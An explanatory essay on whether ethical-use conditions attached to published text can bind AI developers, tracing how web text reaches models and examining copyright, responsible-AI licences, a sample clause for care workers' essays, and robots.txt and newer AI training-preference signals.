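# Can ethical-use conditions attached to published text bind AI developers?

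## What a use condition is and how published text reaches a model

A use condition is a statement by an author or publisher that other people may use a text only in certain ways, or may not use it for a certain purpose. Some photographers have set such conditions for years by allowing free copying but no commercial use. Use conditions now also address developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because developers build these models from enormous amounts of text that other people put on the web for other reasons. Chandrasekhar notes in *New licensing initiatives for AI training data* that the people and communities behind this text express their expectations about its use partly through copyright and partly through moral frameworks and social contracts. A use condition puts an expectation into words, but does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it.

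Conditions about AI fall into three kinds. A refusal forbids AI training. A use limit allows training but forbids certain uses of the resulting model, such as covert surveillance. A values demand allows training only if the authors get a say in how the model behaves or what its outputs favour. Each kind places a greater burden on the developer than the one before. The developer can satisfy a refusal by leaving the text out of its training data. A use limit obliges it to monitor how customers use the model for as long as the model is in service, and a values demand obliges it to share with outsiders decisions that it normally makes alone.

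In an invented example, an association of care workers publishes 2,000 essays of 1,500 words each on its website, three million words in all, about the daily work of looking after sick and old people. The association considers three conditions. The refusal would forbid any AI training on the essays. The use limit would permit training as long as nobody uses the model for covert surveillance of patients. The values demand would permit training only if the developer let the association review, once a year, how the model treats care ethics.

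### From a web page to a model

The essays start on the association's server. A condition can appear under each essay, on the site's terms-of-use page, or in robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors. A human visitor can read all of these, but a crawler, a program that fetches web pages in bulk, usually acts only on robots.txt.

Some AI developers run their own crawlers. Many also rely on Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied samples of the public web since 2007 and gives the copies away. In a submission to a British government consultation, Common Crawl (2024) estimated that its archive supplies 70 to 90 percent of the tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data of nearly all large language models. Common Crawl was arguing for its own legal freedom, and outsiders cannot check the figure for models whose makers keep their data secret. The U.S. Copyright Office's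 report on AI training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, does list web text from Common Crawl among the common sources.

Common Crawl's help page *CCBot* gives the two lines of robots.txt that keep its crawler out: `User-agent: CCBot` and `Disallow: /`. The care workers can therefore tell this one crawler to stay out at no cost, but those lines cannot state a limit on use or a demand about values. Common Crawl told the British government that organisations like it should not have to search terms of service for opt-outs.

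If the crawler fetches the essays, a second copy goes into a public archive that anyone may download. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes one monthly release of 2.14 billion pages, with the raw page records, the extracted text and the sites' robots.txt files in separate sets of files. The raw record includes the full text of any notice under an essay. A developer who downloads only the extracted text does not receive the robots.txt files.

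If the association adds a refusal next year, last year's capture also stays as it was unless Common Crawl deletes it. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Digital Content Next, a trade body for large US publishers, sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding that Common Crawl stop copying and remove existing material. According to Search Engine Land, the letter also alleged that Common Crawl had told some publishers it was complying, but later said that technical costs and delays prevented full removal.

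Next, a developer, or another organization that prepares data for developers, makes a third copy and cuts it down. Few companies describe this work in detail, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of models whose data the institute also released. The researchers stripped the HTML code from archived pages to leave plain text, then removed most of the documents.

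| Step in building the web data | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Plain text from 104 Common Crawl releases | 252.6 billion |
| Filters for spam, adult content, length, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of passages that recur | 9.7 billion |

None of the steps that Ettinger and colleagues list for web pages checks for a use condition, and two could remove one by accident. The last step deletes repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (about eighty words of English), but keeps at least one occurrence. If the association prints the same hundred-word notice under all 2,000 essays, this step deletes nearly every copy of the notice and leaves the essays. A shorter notice may remain, although the step also deletes short text between two longer repeated passages. The other step removes near copies. It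 targets documents that differ only in their headers or footers, and keeps the one with the latest crawl date. If another site reposts an essay without the notice and the crawler visits that site later, this step keeps the version without the notice.

Other builders can lose the notice earlier, when they extract text from web pages. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), on a Turkish language model, describes extracting only each page's main text from Common Crawl's raw records, because the ready-made text files contain boilerplate and leftover menu text. This kind of extraction could easily remove a notice in a page footer. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that data cleaning sometimes removes the name of a work's author or owner, and cites a court filing in which Meta called such removal standard practice in the industry.

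A dataset's licensing documentation can also omit the condition. Common Crawl holds that the duty to comply falls on whoever uses the data, and in its *Frequently Asked Questions* it tells users to respect the terms of the sites it crawled. Yet the licensing note in *CORTEX* (2026), which presents a method for organising web data, refers only to Common Crawl's own liberal terms, not to those of the crawled sites. Common Crawl (2025) published a list of the legal opt-out requests it had received because, it said, many downstream users did not know of them.

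In the next stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts each next token. The training program compares each prediction with the actual token and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, so that the right token becomes more likely. If a notice has survived this far, the model learns to predict its words like those of any other sentence, but nothing in the procedure carries out its instructions. The essays are also a tiny part of the training data. At the usual rate of about four tokens to three English words, they come to four million tokens, or roughly one part in 1.5 million of the 5.93 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix.

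At this point the developer has a copy of the essays in its dataset. AI companies and publishers disagree about whether the model's weights also contain one. The companies told the Copyright Office that a model contains no copy of its training data, while publishers pointed to models that reproduce texts almost word for word.

After pretraining, developers train the model in shorter rounds on smaller, selected datasets, often to make it follow instructions and match human preferences. This is called fine-tuning or post-training. The staff who do it work with the model's weights and new examples, and don't need to see the essays. This is a particular problem for the values demand, because much of the model's conduct takes shape after the stage that uses the care workers' text.

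Finally, the developer releases the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, which lets other companies build new models from them. After Meta released the weights of its Llama 3 models, for example, Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further to make their own models. A company that builds a patient-monitoring product on a model derived this way has probably never had a copy of the essays or of any notice that appeared under them.

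Text can also reach users through grounding, in which a system fetches pages when a user asks a question and gives them to a model to answer from. Grounding can bypass the archive and the training dataset, and a condition that mentions only training does not cover it.

### Copyright, licences and contracts

Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute their texts, subject to exceptions that differ between countries. The right arises when the author writes the text, and no notice is needed. It protects the wording but not facts or ideas, so anyone may learn from the essays how to calm a frightened patient and then write about it. Copying the essays into a dataset, however, may infringe copyright unless the developer has permission or a defence. The law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes the Copyright Office's view that compiling such a dataset "clearly implicates the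 right of reproduction".

A licence is permission to do something that copyright would otherwise forbid. The copyright owner can grant it to one company or to the whole world, and can attach terms. A contract is an exchange of binding promises, and it generally binds only those who agreed to it. Contracts can cover matters outside copyright, which makes them attractive to publishers. Ponsford (2026), in *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping*, reports that some publishers have added search-only contracts to their website terms, and plan to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping and sue those that do not pay. But a developer who took the care workers' essays from Common Crawl may never have visited their website, so it is hard to say when that developer agreed to anything.

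A term in a licence can be a condition or a contractual promise, and the difference affects what an author can sue for. A condition limits the permission the licence grants, so anyone who breaks it has no permission and may be infringing copyright. Breaking a contractual promise is only a breach of contract, because the permission remains in force.

The standard American example is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over model-railway software that Robert Jacobsen had released under a free public licence. According to *Jacobsen v Katzer*, a case summary by Creative Commons, the nonprofit that writes the best-known public licences for text and images, the defendant used the code in commercial software without following the licence. The trial court saw no copyright infringement because it read the licence as unlimited in scope. The appeals court disagreed. The licence granted its rights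 "provided that" the user met certain requirements, and courts generally read those words as creating a condition (Campbell, 2008).

The difference affects which remedies are available. Brooks Pierce's *Federal Circuit Says "Open Source" Licenses Are Enforceable Under Copyright Law* notes that a copyright claim makes an injunction (a court order to stop) easier to obtain and may allow the owner to recover legal fees and statutory damages, which do not require proof of actual loss. The ruling also gives some encouragement to authors with ethical aims because, as Stanford CIS (2008) reports, the court accepted that the interests a licence protects need not be financial. But the requirements in that case concerned matters such as credit and the marking of changes, which are very different from the surveillance of patients.

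A licence binds only someone who needs permission to use the work. Creative Commons explains in its primer on AI training that its licences apply only when copyright requires permission, so their terms do not apply where an exception covers the use. In the United States, the main exception that might apply is fair use, which permits some copying case by case. In the European Union, it is the exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works.

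The care workers' refusal withholds permission, so it has no effect on a developer who doesn't need permission, unless the law gives the refusal itself some effect, as EU law does. The use limit and the values demand offer permission to copy the essays on condition that the developer does something or refrains from something. A developer that an exception already protects can ignore the offer and copy anyway. Creative Commons' *CC License Guidance* concludes that a stricter licence may restrict human readers without preventing AI use, and that the only guarantee against AI use is not to share the work at all.

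Even where a developer needs permission, the condition has to attach to an act that copyright covers. In the Creative Commons licences, the duty to credit the author arises only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it, so private training may never trigger it. The ban on commercial use, however, applies to every use that needs permission. The care workers' use limit is harder to attach because a company can run a surveillance product without copying any of the essays. The limit therefore has to apply to the earlier copying, by making the developer's permission to train depend on what its customers do later.

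### Five tests for a condition

A condition has to pass five tests before it can do more than state a wish.

1. Can a machine or a lawyer apply it? A refusal comes down to yes or no. "Covert surveillance of patients" needs a definition, because a bed sensor that the family knows about and a patient with dementia does not is a hard case. The values demand has to specify what follows if the association dislikes what its yearly review turns up.

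2. Does it stay with the text? A developer can infringe copyright in an essay without ever having seen the notice under it. But a notice that never arrives will not change what the developer does, and a court may find it hard to hold anyone to terms they had no chance to read.

3. Does it bind anyone in law? The answer can differ for the archive, the dataset builder, the developer, the firm that fine-tunes the published weights and the hospital that buys the product, and it can differ again from country to country.

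4. Can anyone notice a breach? With Olmo 3, the care workers could search the released data for their essays. Most developers publish no such data, and a surveillance product gives its buyers no sign of which texts went into the model behind it.

5. Is there a remedy? A court might award money, order a developer to stop, or order it to destroy copies. The association would need the means to sue, and an award of money would leave the patients under surveillance.

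## Writing the condition: ethical source and responsible-AI licences

Programmers were writing ethical conditions into software licences long before today's chatbots. Douglas Crockford, who popularised the JSON data format, added one sentence to an otherwise permissive licence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." He didn't define either word or say who would settle disputes. A surveillance company may sincerely believe that its product does good, and a careful hospital lawyer can't promise that everything the hospital does with the software counts as good.

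The Hippocratic License replaces "Good" with a standard meant to be firmer, drawn from international human rights. It is an ethical source licence, a software licence that makes permission depend on ethical conduct. Version 2.0 referred users to the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The lawyer Mitchell (2020) objected in *Skimming Hippocratic License Version 2.0* that the Declaration consists of broad statements, which are very different from rules of permissible conduct. For instance, it proclaims that men and women of full age have the right to marry. Mitchell asked whether the licence would then permit using software to classify marriage applicants and reject some of them.

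Ethical Source's *Hippocratic License v2.1* has the same broad standard and sends disputes to arbitration under the Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration, with documents public by default. A user may refuse to take part, but its licence then ends immediately. Losing the licence matters only to a user who needs it, and its terms preserve exceptions such as fair use.

Ethical Source's *Hippocratic License v3.0* (2021) replaces the general standard with a list of forbidden acts, including forced labour, torture and arbitrary detention, and cites the human-rights treaties only for context. One item, close to the care workers' concern, forbids "arbitrary interference with a person's privacy, family, home, or correspondence" without that person's express written consent. But a hospital that hides a camera because a patient keeps falling at night has a reason, and the clause provides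 no way to judge whether that reason is good enough to keep the interference from being "arbitrary". The consent rule also does not help with a patient whose dementia prevents her from consenting.

Version 3.0 also has optional modules for particular causes. The one on mass surveillance excludes government agencies and multinational corporations that take part in "mass surveillance programs", whatever they do with the licensed work. This module would stop a multinational that takes part in such a programme from training a spelling checker on the care workers' essays, but it would not stop a small local firm from using them to build hidden bedroom monitors.

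Text authors could adopt version 3.0 unchanged, because it defines "Software" as any copyrighted work. But they would be asking a lot of a developer, because the conditions also cover equal pay, working hours and suppliers' conduct, which are unrelated to how people use the essays. A developer that breaks a condition has 30 days after notice to fix the breach before it loses its permission.

Two other features are more useful to the care workers. A clause near the end lists by number the sections that are conditions of the licence, which makes it harder for a court to read them as mere promises. The licence also gives people harmed by a violation their own right to sue. Corporate Accountability Lab, the legal group that helped to draft the licence, describes this right in *Hippocratic License 3.0 (HL 3.0)* as perhaps the licence's most unusual element. The right would matter in the care workers'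 case because the association owns the copyright but the patients suffer the harm.

### Responsible-AI licences

Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, proposed similar conditions for AI. They argued that companies' ethical guidelines have no legal force and that legislation tends to come late, whereas a licence gives its owner two possible claims, breach of contract and infringement. They warned that an owner relying on a licence must be ready to detect violations and to sue or go to arbitration. They also said that people who create data could set such terms. In practice, model developers have been the main users of these licences.

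The best-known licences of this kind are the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). A letter at the end of the name shows what the licence covers: D for data, A for a finished application, M for a model and S for source code. The prefix "Open", as in OpenRAIL-M, means that users may freely use, change and share the licensed item, even commercially, as long as they observe the bans on harmful uses and impose the same bans on later users.

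*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compares 77 clauses from seven responsible-AI licences and sorts them into 22 kinds of ban. Almost all the licences forbid discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. The bans on surveillance concern the military, or live biometric identification by police in public places, so none of them covers a hidden monitor in a care home. The closest ban is on using personal information to infer further facts about someone without informed consent. This might cover software that infers dementia from a patient's speech, but not software that only records her.

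The Chinese developer DeepSeek used a RAIL-style licence for its early models, and some of the licence's bans are hard to apply. DeepSeek (2023) forbade "inappropriate content subject to applicable regulatory requirements", without naming a regulator or a country. Chinese law governs the licence, so a user in France cannot easily tell whether Chinese rules on content apply to her. Another clause forbids any use that has "the effect of discriminating against or harming individuals" on the basis of known or predicted personal characteristics. This covers unintended effects and sets no threshold for harm. A care home that used the model to decide who gets the only free room near the nurses could breach the clause, because the decision relies on personal characteristics and leaves somebody worse off.

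The duty to pass the bans on is more precise. Anyone who distributes DeepSeek's model, adapts it for others or offers it as an online service must include the same bans, as an enforceable term, in their own agreements with users. They can change many of the other terms. The duty also covers a new model that someone trains on the output of DeepSeek's model to imitate it. If a company fine-tunes the model and sells it to a hospital, the company must include the bans in its contract with the hospital. If it leaves them out, it breaches its licence from DeepSeek, but the hospital may never have agreed to any ban.

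### How many developers use them

McDuff and colleagues counted licences on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Some of the same researchers repeated the count in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025).

| Count | Models under these licences | Share of models with any licence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
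| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| 2025 | about 78,000 | 12.1% |

The first three rows count only licences with the RAIL name. The last row counts every licence that bans certain uses, including those of Meta's Llama models, and its total is calculated from the share. So the number of models kept growing while the share fell by about half, even on the broader definition. Ordinary open-source licences covered 61.5 percent in 2025.

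The 2024 figure is also weaker evidence of developers' convictions than it seems, because people who published modified versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, had to keep the bans in its RAIL-type licence. In McDuff and colleagues' first count, RAIL licences ranked fourth by downloads, behind the permissive Apache and MIT licences and those of Creative Commons.

The same study's researchers also interviewed four people who had released AI projects under such licences, for about half an hour each. One wanted to release work openly but worried about how it would be used. A roboticist wanted terms about physical destruction, which other licences lacked. A third said licensing was "not our expertise", and a fourth had avoided modifying an open-source licence because users would struggle to tell one version from another. These interviews help to explain why developers adopt the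 licences, but they can't show whether the bans change anyone's behaviour, because none of the interviewees was a user bound by them.

The researchers also put a free licence generator online, with ten compulsory bans and fifteen optional ones. People made 308 licences with it in fourteen months. The generator covers models, source code and applications but not data, so the care workers could not use it for their essays.

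The 2025 paper argues that the most urgent need is for tools that show whether users comply. A code scanner can find a licensed program inside another product, but it may not reveal what a hospital does with that product. McDuff and colleagues suggest technical marks that would help trace a model or its output, and a public channel for reporting violations. They also write that these clauses have not been "tested in court". *Jacobsen v. Katzer* is still the nearest American precedent, but it involved no ethical terms, so drafters have to guess how a judge would read an ethical clause.

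### When the condition comes with the text

In most of these licences, a model's developer sets conditions on its users. The care workers need a licence that lets a text's author set conditions on the developer. DeepSeek's licence did not help authors in that position, because it defined the training data and then excluded it, stating, "The Data is not licensed under this License." It also warned users that the model might contain other people's protected works, and left them to bear the risk.

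A supplier of text can, however, bargain for a duty that concerns the trained model. A Microsoft template, for example, obliges a company that trains on someone's data to release the resulting model under an open-source licence. This duty would rule out the care workers' use limit, because open-source licences allow every use. The contract also binds only a developer that signs it.

The closest public precedent is Dolma, a dataset of three trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in August 2023 to train its first Olmo models. It contained web pages, books, academic papers and code. Ai2 compiled these texts but did not write them, so even here the condition came from an intermediary. However, the condition was attached to text and aimed at people who would train models on it.

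Ai2 wrote its own responsible-AI licence, ImpACT, with different terms for low, medium and high risk, and classed its Dolma dataset as medium risk. According to the original download page, Ai2's *Dolma*, users had to give their name and organisation, describe their intended use and tick a box to accept the terms. This largely resolved the doubt about consent that arises with website notices, because everyone who downloaded Dolma from the page had actively agreed.

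*hongxi*, an edit to the Dolma dataset's page proposed by the Hugging Face user maike8888, contains the full text of the medium-risk licence. The licence allowed people to build on Dolma and share the results if they passed on its bans, which included military surveillance and predictive policing. They had to publish a short report about each derivative before releasing it. Ai2 could publicly name anyone who broke the bans and did not remedy the breach within 30 days. It could also demand ownership of a derivative that someone used or distributed in breach of the licence.

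All this depended on what counted as a derivative. The plain-language summary on Ai2's licence page included any model trained on the data. The legal text covered only works that US copyright law would recognise as derivative, and it is disputed whether copyright applies to a model's weights at all. A developer that trained on Dolma to build a military surveillance tool would have broken the licence either way, because the ban also applied to the data. The harder case is a general-purpose model that a customer later uses for surveillance. If the model is not legally a derivative, the licence did not require the developer to pass the bans on to that customer.

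One ban was also far too broad. It covered "fully automated decision-making without a human in the loop", which includes spam filters. AI2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024) has a milder version that allows automated decisions after "requisite diligence" and with safeguards that follow "industry best practices". That wording probably permits spam filters, but users have to work out what the best practices are.

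In April 2024 Ai2 dropped ImpACT for Dolma and adopted ODC-BY, an open data licence that mainly requires credit. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains that researchers had used Dolma in unexpected ways, for instance to work out what data closed models might have been trained on, and that their feedback called for a more flexible licence. At Dolma's release, The Decoder's *AI2 releases Dolma, the largest open-source dataset for LLMs* had reported that some critics thought the licence had too many clauses for Dolma to count as open source. Ai2's announcement of the switch mentions no violation, so Ai2 seems to have dropped the bans because they hindered people it wanted to help.

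The change also applied retroactively, so people who had already downloaded Dolma could use their copies under the new terms, and those who had built on it could drop the bans from their own work. This is a risk for authors who rely on an intermediary to impose their conditions. If the care workers' use limit had remained only as an item on Ai2's list, Ai2 could have removed it without asking them.

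DeepSeek gave up its restrictions nine months later. In January 2025 it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which permits practically any use. DeepSeek (2025) said it had chosen the licence "for clear open access" and invited people to train other models on R1's output. Willison noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-0324* that an updated V3 model, released in March, had the same licence, whereas earlier V3 models had a custom one. Stable Diffusion, by contrast, went from a restricted licence to an open-source one and back.

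### The open-source objection

The people who maintain the definition of open source would not accept any of these licences. The first of free software's four freedoms is to run a program for any purpose, so a licence that forbids military use does not qualify as free software, however reasonable the ban may be. Critics also complain that a criminal will ignore the list of banned uses, while a university researcher has to read it, ask a lawyer about it and check that the licence is compatible with those of everything else in the project. McDuff and colleagues, who favour these licences, acknowledge that code under the GPL, a common open-source licence, may prevent a developer from using an OpenRAIL licence, and that a project with several responsible-AI licences will probably have to follow the strictest combination of their terms.

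Supporters reply that neutrality is also a choice. In Ethical Source's announcement of Hippocratic 3.0, Sameeul Haque, a lawyer at Corporate Accountability Lab, said that a "value-neutral" stance does not exempt the industry from questions of accountability. Contractor and colleagues argue, more practically, that some developers would otherwise withhold their work or release only parts of it, so a licence with a few bans gives the public more.

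The argument from freedom has little force for the care workers, because they never offered their essays as open-source software and authors have always been free to refuse a use. The complaint about burden is much more serious for text than for software. If one in a million of the 9.7 billion documents in Olmo 3's web data had its own list of bans, the developer would have to reconcile about 9,700 lists. Most developers would leave those documents out, so the use limit would have the same effect as a refusal. Authors who want a developer to accept their limit have good reason to agree on a few standard clauses and keep each one narrow.

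### A clause for the care workers

The association's wish was that nobody should use the model for covert surveillance of patients. A workable version might read:

> You may copy these essays to train an AI model, provided that:
>
> (a) you do not use the model for covert monitoring;
>
> (b) whenever you supply the model to others, your agreement with them forbids covert monitoring and requires them to pass on the same ban; and
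>
> (c) if we send you evidence that someone you supply uses the model for covert monitoring, you investigate within 30 days and, unless they stop, end their right to use it.
>
> "Covert monitoring" means using a device or software to record or analyse the speech, image, movements or location of a person receiving care, when nobody has told that person about it. If the person cannot understand the explanation, someone with legal authority to decide for them must have agreed in writing.
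>
> "The model" includes any adapted version of it and any model trained on its output.
>
> Paragraphs (a) to (c) are conditions of this permission. By copying the essays for training, you also promise to meet these conditions.

Under the definition, if a patient with dementia does not know about a bed sensor, it is not enough that the family knows. A person with legal authority must have agreed to it in writing. The clause also avoids the words "arbitrary", "harm" and "surveillance", which would lead to disputes about degree. It defines the model separately because the essays, the model and its output are different things. The *Montreal Data License (MDL)*, which was written for machine-learning data, also defines data, model and output separately.

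Paragraphs (b) and (c) require only things the developer can do. A flat ban on using the model for covert monitoring would put the developer in breach whenever a stranger broke it, and few developers would accept that risk for 2,000 essays. However, the narrower terms give weaker protection. A developer that sells access through its own servers can cut off a hospital, but one that has published its weights can only withdraw permission from someone who already has a copy.

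The terms include the final promise because, by the time anyone finds a hidden monitor, the developer may have finished training and no longer need permission to copy the essays. The association could still sue for breach of that contractual promise, provided it can show that the developer agreed to the terms.

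## Putting the condition where crawlers read it: robots.txt and newer signals

Although a lawyer can apply the care workers' clause, a crawler will fetch the essays without reading it. So the association also has to put at least part of the clause in robots.txt or in a newer signal that AI companies have promised to look for.

### How robots.txt works

The file sits at a fixed address on each website, so every crawler knows where to look. Websites had used it since the 1990s when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published formal rules for it in September 2022 as RFC 9309. The file consists of groups. Each group begins with one or more User-agent lines that name crawlers, and continues with Allow and Disallow lines that name paths on the site:

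```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /members/
Disallow: /essays/
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler for training data. If the file has a group that names GPTBot, the crawler follows that group and ignores the one with the asterisk, which is for crawlers that the file does not name. The example therefore has to repeat the `/members/` line in GPTBot's group, or GPTBot could fetch the members' pages. If two rules match the same page, the one with the longer path wins, so adding `Allow: /essays/welcome` would open one essay to GPTBot and keep the rest closed.

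All of these signals depend on the crawler's cooperation. The specification.website page *robots.txt for AI crawlers* advises sites to keep paywalled pages behind a login because robots.txt "is not a security boundary". It also notes that each subdomain needs its own file, so a rule on the association's main site does not cover essays on a separate blog subdomain.

Allow and Disallow govern only whether a crawler may fetch a page, and RFC 9309 has no rule for how the text may be used afterwards. *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案* (日高, 2026) explains that AI companies filled this gap by using separate crawlers for different purposes. OpenAI, for instance, uses GPTBot for training and OAI-SearchBot for search, so a site can block one and allow the other. But the site has to know every crawler's name and purpose, and add a line whenever a company launches a new one. The method also fails for Common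 Crawl's CCBot, because anyone may download what it collects. If the care workers block CCBot to keep their text from model developers, they also shut out a linguist studying how nurses write.

### Signals about use

A training preference signal is a directive about how text may be used after a crawler has fetched it. Google-Extended was an early one:

```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

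A robots.txt rule for Google-Extended sets what Google may do with a page's text beyond search. No crawler has that name, and Google's ordinary crawler fetches the page for search. According to PPC Land, the rule covers both training future Gemini models and grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI, Google's AI service for businesses. It doesn't affect whether or where a site appears in Google Search. Other companies have no reason to act on it.

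The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, serves the European rule on text and data mining. A site can send these two lines along with a page, or put equivalent statements in a central file or in the page's HTML:

```
tdm-reservation: 1
tdm-policy: ADDRESS-OF-POLICY
```

The 1 reserves the owner's rights, and the optional second line gives the address of a policy on how to get permission. The reservation covers all automated analysis, not just AI training, so it would also apply to a researcher who wanted to count how often the essays mention falls.

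Cloudflare, which delivers and protects many websites, published its Content Signals in September 2025. The three categories are `search`, `ai-input` (grounding) and `ai-train`.

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

A site that includes this line permits search and refuses training. It takes no position on grounding, because the line leaves that category out, and Cloudflare says an omission neither grants nor refuses permission.

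Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a format backed by a group of publishers and technology companies, adds a single line to robots.txt:

```
License: ADDRESS-OF-LICENCE-FILE
```

The file at that address lists permitted and prohibited uses in machine-readable form. It can also set a price, link to the owner's full terms, and distinguish between kinds of user, such as commercial and educational.

Creative Commons took a different approach in its CC signals, which it proposed in June 2025. An owner refuses AI use but makes an exception for developers who give something back. Depending on the signal, that means credit alone, or credit together with a contribution to the owner, a contribution to the wider commons, or openness about the resulting model. In the proposed notation, this line refuses AI use unless the developer gives credit:

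```
Content-Usage: ai=n;exceptions=cc-cr
```

The notation comes from the IETF's AI Preferences working group, which has been trying for nearly two years to agree on a common standard. One of its drafts, by Illyes and Thomson (2025), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, adds a Content-Usage line to robots.txt and to the header that a server sends with each page:

```
User-agent: *
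Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

Here the site lets crawlers fetch everything but refuses training. Under this draft, a page that a crawler is barred from fetching has no usage preference, so if the care workers blocked every crawler from the essays, they would be stating no preference about training.

The categories come from a companion draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026). The version of August 2026 has only two, `train-ai` and `search`, and a site can set each to `y` or `n`. A note at the top says in capitals that the contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS". A September version added a third category, `ai-use`, for giving a model a page that the user did not supply, and 日高 reports that it carries the same warning. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) describes the definitions of training and search as largely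 settled, while the group still argues over grounding and similar uses. Few sites seem to have added the line yet. Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* found in August that deployments were limited to the authors' own demonstrations.

The definition of training has a gap that matters to the care workers. In the September version, `train-ai` excludes models that perform "exclusively non-generative tasks". A company could therefore use the essays to train a classifier that sorts transcripts of patients' speech for signs of dementia without violating `train-ai=n`, even though the association wants to prevent this kind of secret listening.

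### The shared signal of October 2026

On 30 October 2026, before the working group had finished, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour one shared refusal of training. Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, had submitted the specification to the IETF that day. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces its example:

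```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The site refuses training on everything except its press kit, for which it states a preference in favour. The User-agent line normally names a crawler, but here it names a use. The abstract of Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* stresses that this needs no new grammar. Existing software can already read groups in this format, which is the signal's main advantage over a Content-Usage line, since Google's current parser discards lines it does not recognise. *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* (Kessler, 2026) adds that the double underscore is there because some parsers match names loosely and might otherwise mistake the signal for a crawler.

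As with Google-Extended, the group does not stop any crawler. A company that honours it may still fetch the essays for search or grounding, and only has to keep them out of training.

Under Kelley's draft, a group for `*` never counts as a training preference, even if it blocks the whole site. Kelley told the working group that, as a result, every robots.txt file published before the announcement expresses no preference. Counting the asterisk would be worse for the many sites that have a group reading `User-agent: *` and `Allow: /`, often written long before anyone trained a chatbot, because those sites would appear to have agreed to training. The rule may still seem unfair to sites that had blocked all crawlers.

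The companies' pledges differ in date and in scope.

| Company | When it will honour the signal | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Began on 30 October 2026, with a gradual rollout | Training |
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | Training only; grounding has its own setting |
| Google | "Early 2027" | Training, and grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI unless the site has a separate rule for Google-Extended |
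| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Training; its existing crawler rules stay in force |

Anthropic says its rollout will cover all its services "over time and globally". In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI calls the effort voluntary and promises details later. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, could not tell from OpenAI's documents which rule would apply if a site refused training through the shared signal but admitted GPTBot, and recommends keeping the two consistent. Meta has made no commitment. Phillips (2026), in *One Signal, Three Decisions*, found on 28 November that the signal was not yet fully live at all four companies. TheDropTimes' *Drupal AI Training Controls and Content Rights Gaps* (2026) notes that Kelley revised the draft on 16 November. The draft is still one person's submission,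 with no formal standing at the IETF.

If a site refuses training through the shared signal and has no rule for Google-Extended, Google plans to treat it as refusing Google-Extended too. Suppose the care workers want families to find their advice through Gemini but do not want Google to train on it. Refusing training through the shared signal would also remove their essays from Gemini's grounded answers. An explicit Allow for Google-Extended would bring them back, but Google-Extended also covers training, and Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to refuse training while keeping grounding. AI summaries in Google Search have separate controls.

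Microsoft will apply the shared signal to training and a new page-level setting to grounding. The setting has three values: Allow, Disallow and DisallowExtended. DisallowExtended lets Microsoft's own products answer from the page but bars the grounding services it sells to other businesses from doing so. On 1 March 2027, Microsoft will stop honouring two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, which some sites have used since 2023 to limit AI use. It will ignore them earlier across a whole site if it detects either of the new preferences there, so a publisher that converts a few pages first may lose the old protection on all the others.

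### How publishers reacted

Publishers' representatives were mostly unimpressed. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, reports that Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' coalition concerned with standards, called the companies' joint move "the antithesis" of the standards process because they backed a draft before the IETF had reviewed it. Springer also objected that the draft treats training as permitted unless a publisher opts out. Under the draft, a site that sends no signal has expressed no preference, but a company that already trains on whatever it can fetch will continue to do so, so Springer's objection has practical force.

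Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that sells advertising for independent publishers, called the signal "window dressing" but saw some value in having one more control. The four companies have not promised to stop buying text from other firms' crawlers or using Common Crawl. For the care workers this is the more serious objection, since their essays would probably reach most developers through Common Crawl.

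Abu-Fadel also cites a count by ScalePost, a firm that tracks AI crawlers. The four companies' crawlers made about a billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days, and only 0.15 percent were for robots.txt. That share is about 1.5 million requests, or up to about 1,000 per property per day. The low percentage does not by itself show that the crawlers neglect robots.txt, because a crawler may keep a copy of the file for up to 24 hours and does not need to fetch it before every page.

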